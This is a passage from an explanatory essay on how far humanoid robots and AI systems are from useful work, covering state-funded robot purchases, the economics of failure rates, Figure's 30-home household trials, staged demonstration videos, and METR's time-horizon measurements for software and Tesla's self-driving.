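An employer who pays full price for a robot has a reason to get rid of it if it doesn't work, but in China much of the money for humanoids comes from the state. National and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier, according to Daily Observer. The contracts UBTech won with state-owned companies in the last quarter of 2025 were worth more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year.

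One of UBTech's public customers is a training centre in Liuzhou, where people steer more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks to produce data. A member of staff said the robots do these tasks at 20% of human speed or output but might catch up in two to three years. The centre buys humanoids because they still need training, and it would buy them whether they were slightly bad or very bad at carrying crates. The purchase is therefore almost no evidence of how capable they are.

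Official targets make the numbers even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports a national initiative to deploy more than 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, while Xinhua describes the goal as building the capacity to deploy that many, which is easier to meet. Rai (2026), in *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human*, reports that thousands have already gone to logistics hubs, battery factories and other sites, with government support. If China meets its target, that will reflect policy at least as much as what the robots can do.

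Private buyers can also order robots before the robots work well. UBTech's chief brand officer said in January that its Walker S2 reaches only 30% to 50% of human productivity, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that manufacturers are racing to order it anyway, for fear of falling behind competitors. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to take 1,000 to 2,000 robots from the British company Humanoid by 2032, with the first due between December 2026 and June 2027. But *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Humanoid has agreed to buy more than half of certain robot joint parts from Schaeffler, probably at least a million of them, so Schaeffler would have a reason to support its customer even if the robots were mediocre.

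### Why a much better robot may still have no job

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift, and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure. At a 10% failure rate, fixing the 100 failures takes 500 minutes. That is longer than the shift, so the person might as well make the picks instead. At 1%, the fixes take 50 minutes, and at 0.1% they take five.

Whether 50 minutes is acceptable depends on what the robot costs. Suppose the robot costs $150 a shift, including everything needed to run it, and a worker paid $20 an hour would need the whole eight-hour shift to make the same picks. The robot then replaces $160 of labour.

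| Failure rate | Time spent on failures | Wages for that time | Employer's gain or loss per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 minutes | $167 | Loses $157 |
| 1% | 50 minutes | $17 | Loses $7 |
| 0.1% | 5 minutes | $2 | Gains $8 |

The employer hires the robot only after the second tenfold improvement, which is worth $15 a shift, even though the first is worth $150. Since many warehouses have similar costs, they might all start to hire robots at about the same time. Someone counting employed robots would see no change during the first improvement, then a sudden breakthrough during the second, less valuable one.

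The threshold depends on the wage. At $30 an hour, the employer gains $65 a shift from the robot that fails 1% of the time. At $5 an hour, even a perfect robot would lose money, because it would replace $40 of labour at a cost of $150. The same robot could therefore be widely used in one country and not at all in another. China's State Grid, a power company, plans to spend $1 billion on robots for maintenance and inspection, each of which would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour, according to state media. With savings that large, a power company can accept a worse robot than a warehouse can, especially if the robot keeps people away from dangerous equipment.

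The time a failure takes to fix matters as much as how often failures happen. If someone can refold a rejected towel in 15 seconds, then a 1% failure rate over 1,000 towels takes two and a half minutes to fix, instead of the 50 minutes in the table. This probably helps explain why Dyna's robots have paying clients at a 99% success rate, which would be poor for a machine that handled glass.

Errors also compound when a task has many steps. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time, and to succeed 99% of the time it could fail only about once in 10,000 steps. A warehouse robot that drops one item can go on to the next, but a robot that fits the wrong plank to a wardrobe may spoil all the work that follows.

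The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the robot can't correct them. If it noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing 100 steps at 99% reliability per step would rise from 37% to about 61%. Mistakes are easier to correct in some tasks than in others. Rivière and Denain point out that errors in cooking can't be recovered from because of timing, and cooking is in their lowest row.

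### Costs beyond the machine

The robot itself is often the smaller part of the cost of putting it to work. In Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, says that robots account for about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying them. Most of the rest goes on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy machinery. At that ratio, a $75,000 robot costs $375,000 to deploy, or $150 a shift if it works two shifts a day, 250 days a year, for five years.

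Humanoids might avoid some of these costs because they are lighter than conventional industrial robots. According to Understanding AI, Agility still keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from staff, though it plans to let them work near people by making them slow down or stop when someone approaches. 1X, which wants to put humanoids in homes, has built a light robot with some give in its movements, but still won't let families with young children join its trial. A robot on wheels is safer in that it doesn't fall over when it loses power, but it can't use stairs.

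Setting a robot up also takes work. The Kuavo robots at the bearing factory couldn't hold parts steadily when they arrived and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. Oil on the floor, passing people and changing light required further adjustment. If better AI shortened setup, robots could take on small jobs that don't now justify weeks of preparation, even at the same success rate.

Employers need extra robots because batteries run down. A Figure 03 lasts about four hours, so the company used three to keep one position on the belt staffed around the clock. The best four-legged robots last two hours, and wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours.

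Rivière and Denain think speed matters less, since a robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. That is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so a robot can be two and a half times slower than a worker and still do as much in a day. But they also estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower, which would limit them to about 25% to 83% of a worker's daily output. In a home this may not matter, because the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

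### How far use lags behind capability

Like Brooks, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that employers may take years to use a machine that already works. In his AI as Normal Technology essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he notes that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. In a set of slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users adopt them, and organisations change how they work. Each stage takes time, and progress at the first doesn't remove the delays at the others.

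Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. In a later guide to their views, AI as Normal Technology says that AI must reach a threshold of capability to have a large effect, but that reaching it is not always enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Narayanan's argument is easier to make for robots than for software, because someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot.

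If he is right, robots can do more than their use at work suggests. The 14 tasks allow a rough check. By the reviewers' definitions, robots have no real deployment in ten of them. In three of the ten, robots have done most of what the task requires in a laboratory, so a lag in deployment could explain why they aren't at work. In the other seven, they can't yet do the task properly even in tests, and that inability explains most of those cases. The 14 tasks are not a random sample of human work, and a longer list could give quite different proportions. Still, they give some support to people who assume that if a robot isn't used for a job, it can't do it.

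The lag can last years even after a robot is nearly good enough. GXO will have taken more than three years to get from its first trial of Digit to a second and third warehouse.

China's state-funded humanoids are a counterexample to Narayanan's argument, because they have gone into training centres and factories before they could do the work at a useful speed. The argument fits buyers who wait until a machine is worth its cost, but it fits less well when a government or an anxious manufacturer pays for machines in the hope that they will improve.

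His argument also implies that a successful test overstates what will happen soon, and the evidence for this is stronger. A viewer who watched Figure's robot nearly match an intern might have expected parcel workers to lose their jobs within a year or two, but companies that sell robots, or write enthusiastically about them, expect slower change. Aitu's general manager thinks robots coordinated across several tasks will begin to spread only between 2028 and 2030, after factories have spent 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can handle individual processes. City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on the more technical work in car factories, such as welding and wiring, for at least eight years. Samsung is much more optimistic. According to Vedomosti, the company plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines.

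The lag affects which kind of AI working robots use. According to Rivière and Denain, the tasks with established commercial use, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simple enough that purpose-built systems already do them well. The leading companies use large pretrained robot models for harder household and industrial tasks, most of which are still at the laboratory stage. The performance of robots in regular commercial use is therefore rather weak evidence of how good the newest models are, and employers have not yet had much chance to adopt or abandon robots that run on those models.

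## Controlled tests of robots on everyday tasks

The best evidence about robots that run on the newest models comes from tests. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a robot sports event that included kickboxing, published a challenge called *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. It lists 15 chores in five events, and each event has a bronze, a silver and a gold medal.

### The Humanoid Olympics

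Holson picked chores that he thought robots couldn't learn in the usual way, by copying recordings of teleoperation. The robots generally had no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate to perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, but Holson thought a robot would need to feel forces to spread peanut butter, and a many-fingered hand to turn a sock inside out. To win, a robot had to do the chore autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

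He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 chores about three and a half months after he issued the challenge. Two other teams had each done one, which left three medals unclaimed in January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
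|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence) |
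| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks, presumably because it includes peeling an orange, which the company's robot did with a tool. The rules forbid tools, and the company itself doesn't count that attempt. The task involving a key is a borderline case because the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted to drop a keyring into its hand. He has kept a stricter version of that task open.

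The company put little special effort into this. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), most of the work was collecting data, and most chores needed under nine hours of it. The company then fine-tuned its existing robot model on each chore, training it a little further on that chore alone. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. They were also slow, and Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

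They also noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson has the same worry about the other chores. He told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

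Holson was wrong about touch, though. The robots had no force sensors, but they managed with wrist cameras close enough to the fingers to show how far the knife bent and how much the bread squashed. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

In January 2026 he published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a harder set of 15 more tasks. They include separating an egg yolk using the shell, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Some readers had complained that the robots in the first round waved a sponge without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. In August 2026 his page still listed no winners.

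In April the Chinese company Xingdong Era made another claim on the first set, saying its robot had peeled an orange by hand, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. Holson's page still listed the orange as unclaimed in August, though he may not have updated it.

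### Figure's trials in 30 homes

The Humanoid Olympics did not show whether a robot could do a chore somewhere it had never been. Roboticists use the word generalisation for success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) had described generalisation as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Rivière and Denain found that the company's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects. They also found that nobody had really tested generalisation on most other household tasks. Even when folding laundry or tidying up, robots had not shown that they could cope with an unfamiliar appliance, or with dried food when they had trained on fresh food.

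Figure ran a much larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The company had collected no data in those homes. It brought toys, towels and bedding that were not in the model's training data for these chores, and the robots used the beds, sofas and folding surfaces already there. Figure calls this "zero-shot", but the robots had been trained on all three chores elsewhere, and each chore used a separately fine-tuned version of the model.

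The grading was strict. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the criteria in advance and gave no credit for partly finished chores. A towel's four corners had to meet within about an inch. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

Figure also tested a version without pretraining, the general training a model gets before it is trained on a particular chore. Helix 2.5 was pretrained on a large collection of data on human behaviour. Both versions had the same design and the same training on the chores. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary in Korean, gives the counts.

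| Chore | With the human-behaviour data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives the last figure as 9%. Either way, the human-behaviour data made a very large difference.

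Tony Zhao, who runs the competitor Sunday Robotics, said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and that these robots fail nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, another competitor developing humanoids, said the results prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalise. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园), explains that Ensslen uses "generalise" to mean working in a new place every time.

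Zhao is right about usefulness. An owner who asked for all three chores every day would get all three done about one day in six (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40). Ensslen's standard seems too demanding, because under it a robot that succeeds 8% of the time in an unfamiliar house gets the same verdict as one that succeeds 56% of the time. The choice of homes is a better reason for caution. The article's author thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes, and a house with children, pets and a week's washing on the floor would presumably be harder.

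### How the scoring changes a result

Sunday Robotics reports that its robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) at folding clothes, compared with 62% for Figure's robot folding towels. But GeekPark points out that each attempt in Sunday's test involved a single garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket.

If each item has the same chance of success, independently of the others, Figure's 62% success rate on batches of four towels works out to roughly 89% per towel, and Sunday's 99% per garment works out to about 96% for four in a row. Sunday's robot is still well ahead, with about one failure per hundred items to Figure's 11, but clothes and towels are different jobs, and Sunday's rate doesn't come from the same 30 homes.

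The same conversion changes the order of Figure's own results.

| Chore | Whole chore completed | Items that all had to go right | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 67% | 4 (two pillows, two duvet corners) | 91% |
| Folding towels | 62% | 4 | 89% |
| Tidying toys | 40% | About 14 | 94% |

Tidying toys goes from the robot's worst chore to its best when success is measured per item instead of per room. Its per-room score is the lowest mainly because there were more chances to fail. The per-item figures are estimates, and probably too high, because failures are likely to cluster in difficult homes. Even so, they show that counting toys instead of rooms can change which chore looks hardest.

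Some testers give credit for partial success. In the Humanoid Olympics, Physical Intelligence's robots completed 52% of attempts but averaged 72% progress through the chores. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data before, and it completed no attempts and averaged 9% progress. Partial credit helps researchers see whether a robot fails at the first step or the last. Owners may care about partial progress too. A robot that puts away 12 of 14 toys fails by Figure's rules, but it saves someone most of the work. Partial progress is less helpful if the robot leaves a sandwich half-made and a jar on the floor.

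A test with more attempts gives a more precise result. A robot that succeeds in five attempts out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. With 56 successes in 140 attempts, as in the toy test, the range narrows to roughly 32% to 48%. Even that range is a little too narrow, because Figure made four or five attempts at each chore in each home, and attempts in the same room have the same furniture and lighting.

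Running many attempts takes a lot of work because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests of language models don't require this work. Figure's two versions made 840 attempts between them, so people had to scatter toys, crumple towels or mess up beds 840 times. How people reset the scene also affects the score. If they always put the towel back in the same place, the robot can succeed by repeating one movement. Figure's staff left the towels at random angles and spread the toys over floors, sofas and tables.

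Success rates also depend on the time limit. Holson allows a robot ten times as long as he takes himself, which gives it 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover and time for many retries. With a limit of twice his time, the success rates would probably have been much lower. ByteDance's shoe-lacing robot, another of Rivière and Denain's examples, gets the lace through the eyelet 83% of the time but takes about five times as long as a person, so it would be of little use to a shoe factory.

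Comparisons between two robot models avoid some of these problems, because a lenient rule helps both models. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for various tasks, with specialist models each trained on only one task. Rivière and Denain report that the institute used 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, and that the pretrained model did as well as the specialists or better on nearly all tasks. This result is less dramatic than Figure's jump from 8% to 56%, perhaps because a specialist with enough examples of its one task has less to gain from pretraining. Still, all three companies found that broad training helps, and Toyota's test is the largest of the three. It is good evidence about how to train robots, but it doesn't by itself show how close they are to being useful.

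### Tests by outsiders

Physical Intelligence, Figure and Toyota all tested their own models. RoboArena is an independent alternative, which *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes as a community-run service with tournament-style ratings. Volunteers compare models in pairs, and each model is rated by its wins and losses. This takes fewer expensive trials than testing every model on every task, and because the volunteers choose the tasks, developers can't easily train for them in advance.

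People have still tried to game the ratings. Some teams volunteered as judges but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could let a team abandon the ones that were going badly for its own model. The ratings also only compare models with each other, so the top two would rank in the same order whether they completed 10% and 5% of their tasks or 90% and 85%.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a widely repeated figure from Stanford's AI Index, that robots still fail roughly 88% of household tasks. Helix 2.5 failed 44% of the time at three chores that Figure had chosen and trained it to do. The two numbers are compatible because there is no standard list of household tasks. A longer list or less training would push the failure rate up. Neither number is a general failure rate for robots at housework, since each depends mostly on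 which tasks were chosen and how much the robot was trained on them.

Public competitions put many robots through the same events. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had more than 2,000 robots in 50 events, up from about 500 in 25 the year before. The events included nine practical scenarios, such as household tasks and emergency rescue, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor in Australia, thought that some of these mundane events offered more insight than the spectacular ones. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that the robots set sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, so it may be a while before a robot can hammer Holson's nail.

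Robot sprints mislead people because a person who could run that fast could certainly use a hammer. Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". A robot's failures can mislead people too. A person who couldn't hammer a nail would probably be bad at most physical work, but a robot that couldn't might still be good at carrying crates.

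### Demonstrations, editing and remote control

The public mostly sees robots in demonstration videos, which show something close to the best case. If a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, a team that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success to show viewers.

Before the trials in 30 homes, Figure released a video of a humanoid running an earlier model, Helix 02. It unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the footage took. Still, the video shows that the robot completed the whole sequence at least once, and a robot that made a serious mistake in 10% of its actions would get through all 61 only about once in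 600 attempts. So the robot was probably fairly reliable at each step, at least in that kitchen.

Longer footage is better, but it can also be selective. Figure's chief executive posted four hours of video when he announced the home trials of Helix 2.5 (Adcock, 2026). Spread over the 420 attempts, that would be 34 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to fold four towels. The video must leave out most of the trials or speed them up, so the published counts are more useful.

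Video editing can hide a robot's slowness as well as its failures. The company Skild AI showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case, but the playback speed varied so much that Rivière and Denain could tell only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. Holson required normal-speed video in his first round but dropped the rule for the second, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to comply.

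Human help is harder to spot. In a Berkeley demonstration of a robot assembling a simple IKEA shelf, the robot positioned the planks, but a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold. That help was visible, but a remote operator is usually out of sight. Remote operators probably controlled Tesla's humanoids when they served drinks. When a person controls a robot remotely, its performance shows almost nothing about its software.

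Occasional help can mislead nearly as much. Suppose a robot gets each step of a ten-step chore right 95% of the time, and an operator takes over whenever it goes wrong. Every chore gets finished, but without the operator the robot would finish only about 60% of them. 1X is selling its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 with what it calls basic autonomy. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. An owner's satisfaction may therefore reflect the expert's skill rather than the robot's.

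### What one success rate can establish

A success rate from a well-run trial is good evidence of how capable robots are now, for the chores and conditions tested. Figure's trials are strong evidence that robots can do housework in an unfamiliar home but can't be trusted with it. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Helix 2.5 is well short of that reliability on whole chores.

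Such a success rate is also closer to the minimum the AI can achieve than the maximum. Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything it could to raise its 52% success rate. The robot was also unable to do two of the gold-medal tasks because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve and unsuited to peeling an orange. With a narrower gripper, the robot might have won another medal without any improvement in the AI.

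But a single success rate, like a single failure, doesn't show how quickly robots are improving. Figure's 8% and 56% compare two versions of the same model in the same set of trials. The difference measures what the human-behaviour data added, not progress over time, and the model could have taken months or years to develop.

Holson's challenge comes closer to measuring a rate of progress, since nobody had claimed its medals in September 2025 and most had been claimed by the end of December. This counts against predictions that these chores would take years. But the three and a half months partly reflect how long it took for somebody to try. The company used a model it already had and needed only a few hours of data per chore, so it might have managed several of the chores in September if it had tried then.

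Even a comparison of two success rates can mislead if the test changes between them. Infobae reports that Figure compared Helix 2.5 with the older Helix 02 on the same chore. Helix 02 had practised in the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 had half as much practice data and worked in 30 homes it had never seen, yet its success rate was the same.

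## Measured rates of improvement

Measuring the pace of progress requires taking the same measurement on at least two dates. Robots won most of the medals in Holson's first challenge, and his page listed none for them in the second, but the second was harder, so the results don't measure a rate of progress. A third date helps a great deal, because two aren't enough to tell a steady trend from a single jump.

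The measured rate of improvement also depends on the unit. A robot whose success rate rises from 50% to 51% has hardly changed, but one that goes from 98% to 99% fails half as often, and no robot can go past 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no upper limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

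### How METR compared different kinds of work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

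A short task repeated many times is still a short task. In METR's example, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, Figure's 200-hour run at the conveyor belt was a three-second task done about 250,000 times.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the idea to other kinds of work. METR took published scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, and estimated how long a person would need for each task. Some of these estimates were rough. For one set of contest maths problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions.

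In fitting the curve, METR assumed that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and on its own software tasks that factor is about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, about 35% for a two-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed the same factor and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

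In software, science questions and maths contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast, so METR described that work as about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

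METR could not say whether the kinds of work with very short time horizons would catch up or stagnate. Computer use, where models scored very low in early 2025, has since largely caught up. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model is within about six percentage points of people on one of the two computer-use tests that METR used.

### Where the driving figure comes from

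Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) drives the car while a person supervises. A disengagement is when the person takes over. METR took the average distance between disengagements from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two independent apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.

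Suppose, for illustration, that a version goes 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. The city miles take 100 minutes and the highway miles take 50, so the mean time between failures, k, is 150 minutes.

The 50% horizon is shorter than this. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of a failure in any one minute is about 1/k. The chance of driving t minutes without one is (1 − 1/k)^t, the same compounding that makes a robot likely to fail somewhere in a 100-step job. For large k this is very close to e^(−t/k). To find the drive that succeeds half the time, set it equal to one half:

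e^(−t/k) = 1/2, so t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

With k at 150 minutes, the horizon is about 104 minutes. The horizon is below the mean because a few very long drives pull the mean up. About 63% of drives would have a failure before 150 minutes.

Multiplying by ln 2 doesn't change the doubling time, because it shrinks every version's figure by the same proportion. Requiring a higher success rate doesn't change it either. A drive that succeeds 99% of the time can last only about k/100, or a minute and a half in the example, but this limit doubles whenever k doubles. A passenger who insisted on 99% would find the car nearly useless, even though the 99% figure was growing exactly as fast as the 50% figure.

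METR found that the real figure had grown by about 0.6 doublings a year, and 12 months divided by 0.6 is 20 months.

### Five years at two speeds

Suppose two systems both have a one-minute horizon. One doubles every four months and the other every 20.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20 months | 32 minutes | 2 minutes |
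| 40 months | 17 hours | 4 minutes |
| 60 months | 546 hours | 8 minutes |

In five years, the first system's horizon doubles 15 times, growing by a factor of 32,768, while the second's doubles three times, growing by a factor of eight. An employer who needed an hour-long job done would reject both systems at the start, and a newspaper could report the two rejections in the same words. After about two years, the first system could do the job half the time, while the second would need nearly ten years to reach that success rate.

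The starting level can also mislead in the other direction. If the slower system started with a horizon of an hour and the faster one with a minute, the slower one would look far better at first, but the faster one would overtake it in about two and a half years.

The figure of 546 hours is not reliable as a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues for five years, and small differences in the doubling time have a large effect over that period. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 16,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 1.5 million-fold. METR has published both doubling times for the same software tasks, measured from different starting years.

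### Newer figures for software

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its software estimates using a larger set of tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. The estimates from the old tasks were 165 and 109 days, so progress had looked about a fifth slower only because the tasks were different.

METR has since had trouble finding hard enough tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was 12 hours, but the uncertainty range ran from five to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

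In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

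The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So it is fairly safe to say that software horizons have recently doubled every three to five months, at least on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI likewise found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and doubts that the speed-up is as general as it looks.

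### Newer figures for driving

METR does not seem to have repeated the Tesla calculation, so the 20-month figure dates from 2025. Repeating it now would be harder, because Tesla's cars now count how far a driver has gone without taking over, which gives drivers a reason not to take over. In 2026 one driver reached 25,000 miles. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that some drivers let the car make minor mistakes rather than end a streak, and that others take over in ways the counter doesn't register, such as pressing the park button while moving. The distance between recorded disengagements could therefore rise without any improvement in the software.

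However, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, concludes from US crash reports that crashes with the company's FSD software engaged have increased faster than the miles driven. Harder driving could account for some of this increase, since city roads rose from 36% of the miles to 42% in about a year. But highway crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 160% while the highway share of the miles fell, so the shift to city roads probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

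The streak counter might explain part of both trends. A driver who is reluctant to take over will record fewer disengagements and may have more crashes, even with the same software. This makes it hard to measure how fast the software is improving from either series.

Tesla has also started running taxis without a supervisor in the car. They had covered 380,000 miles by late July 2026 and a million by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). This is impressive growth in deployment, and Tesla would presumably not have removed the supervisors if it thought the cars were getting worse, but the mileage doesn't measure how often the cars fail.

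### Whether 4 months and 20 months are comparable

The drivers in the Tesla data chose when to switch the software on. METR notes that they may use it only where they know it works, which would make the measured horizon too long. The effect on the doubling time is less obvious. If drivers use the software on harder roads as it improves, they will keep running into new failures, and the measured improvement will be slower than the real improvement.

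METR considered it a bigger problem that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data. Teslarati reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. As early as 2017, Waymo claimed thousands of miles between interventions, though METR isn't sure how to interpret this. If the claim is accurate, even 2,000 miles at 30 mph would be 67 hours of driving, for a 50% horizon of about 46 hours. The best language models at the start of 2020 had horizons of seconds. For software and reasoning, METR included only models that set a new record, so it compared the leaders in those fields with Tesla, which was probably not the leader in driving.

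The driving data also come from public roads, while the other data come from benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and METR did not know whether progress on real work was slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that it is. Using figures from inside two AI companies, it estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. The paper also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations. That finding covers only five months at one company, and some of the gap in task length arises because the people in METR's benchmark had less experience of the particular work than company staff. Still, if AI improves more slowly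 at real software work than on benchmarks, part of the difference between four months and 20 comes from comparing benchmark results with performance on public roads.

METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, but driving for an hour may not be a single long task, because most of it consists of short manoeuvres that have little to do with each other. In a long programming task, by contrast, each fix can depend on what went wrong before. The driving horizon may therefore mostly measure reliability at short tasks, while the software horizon also measures the ability to manage long ones.

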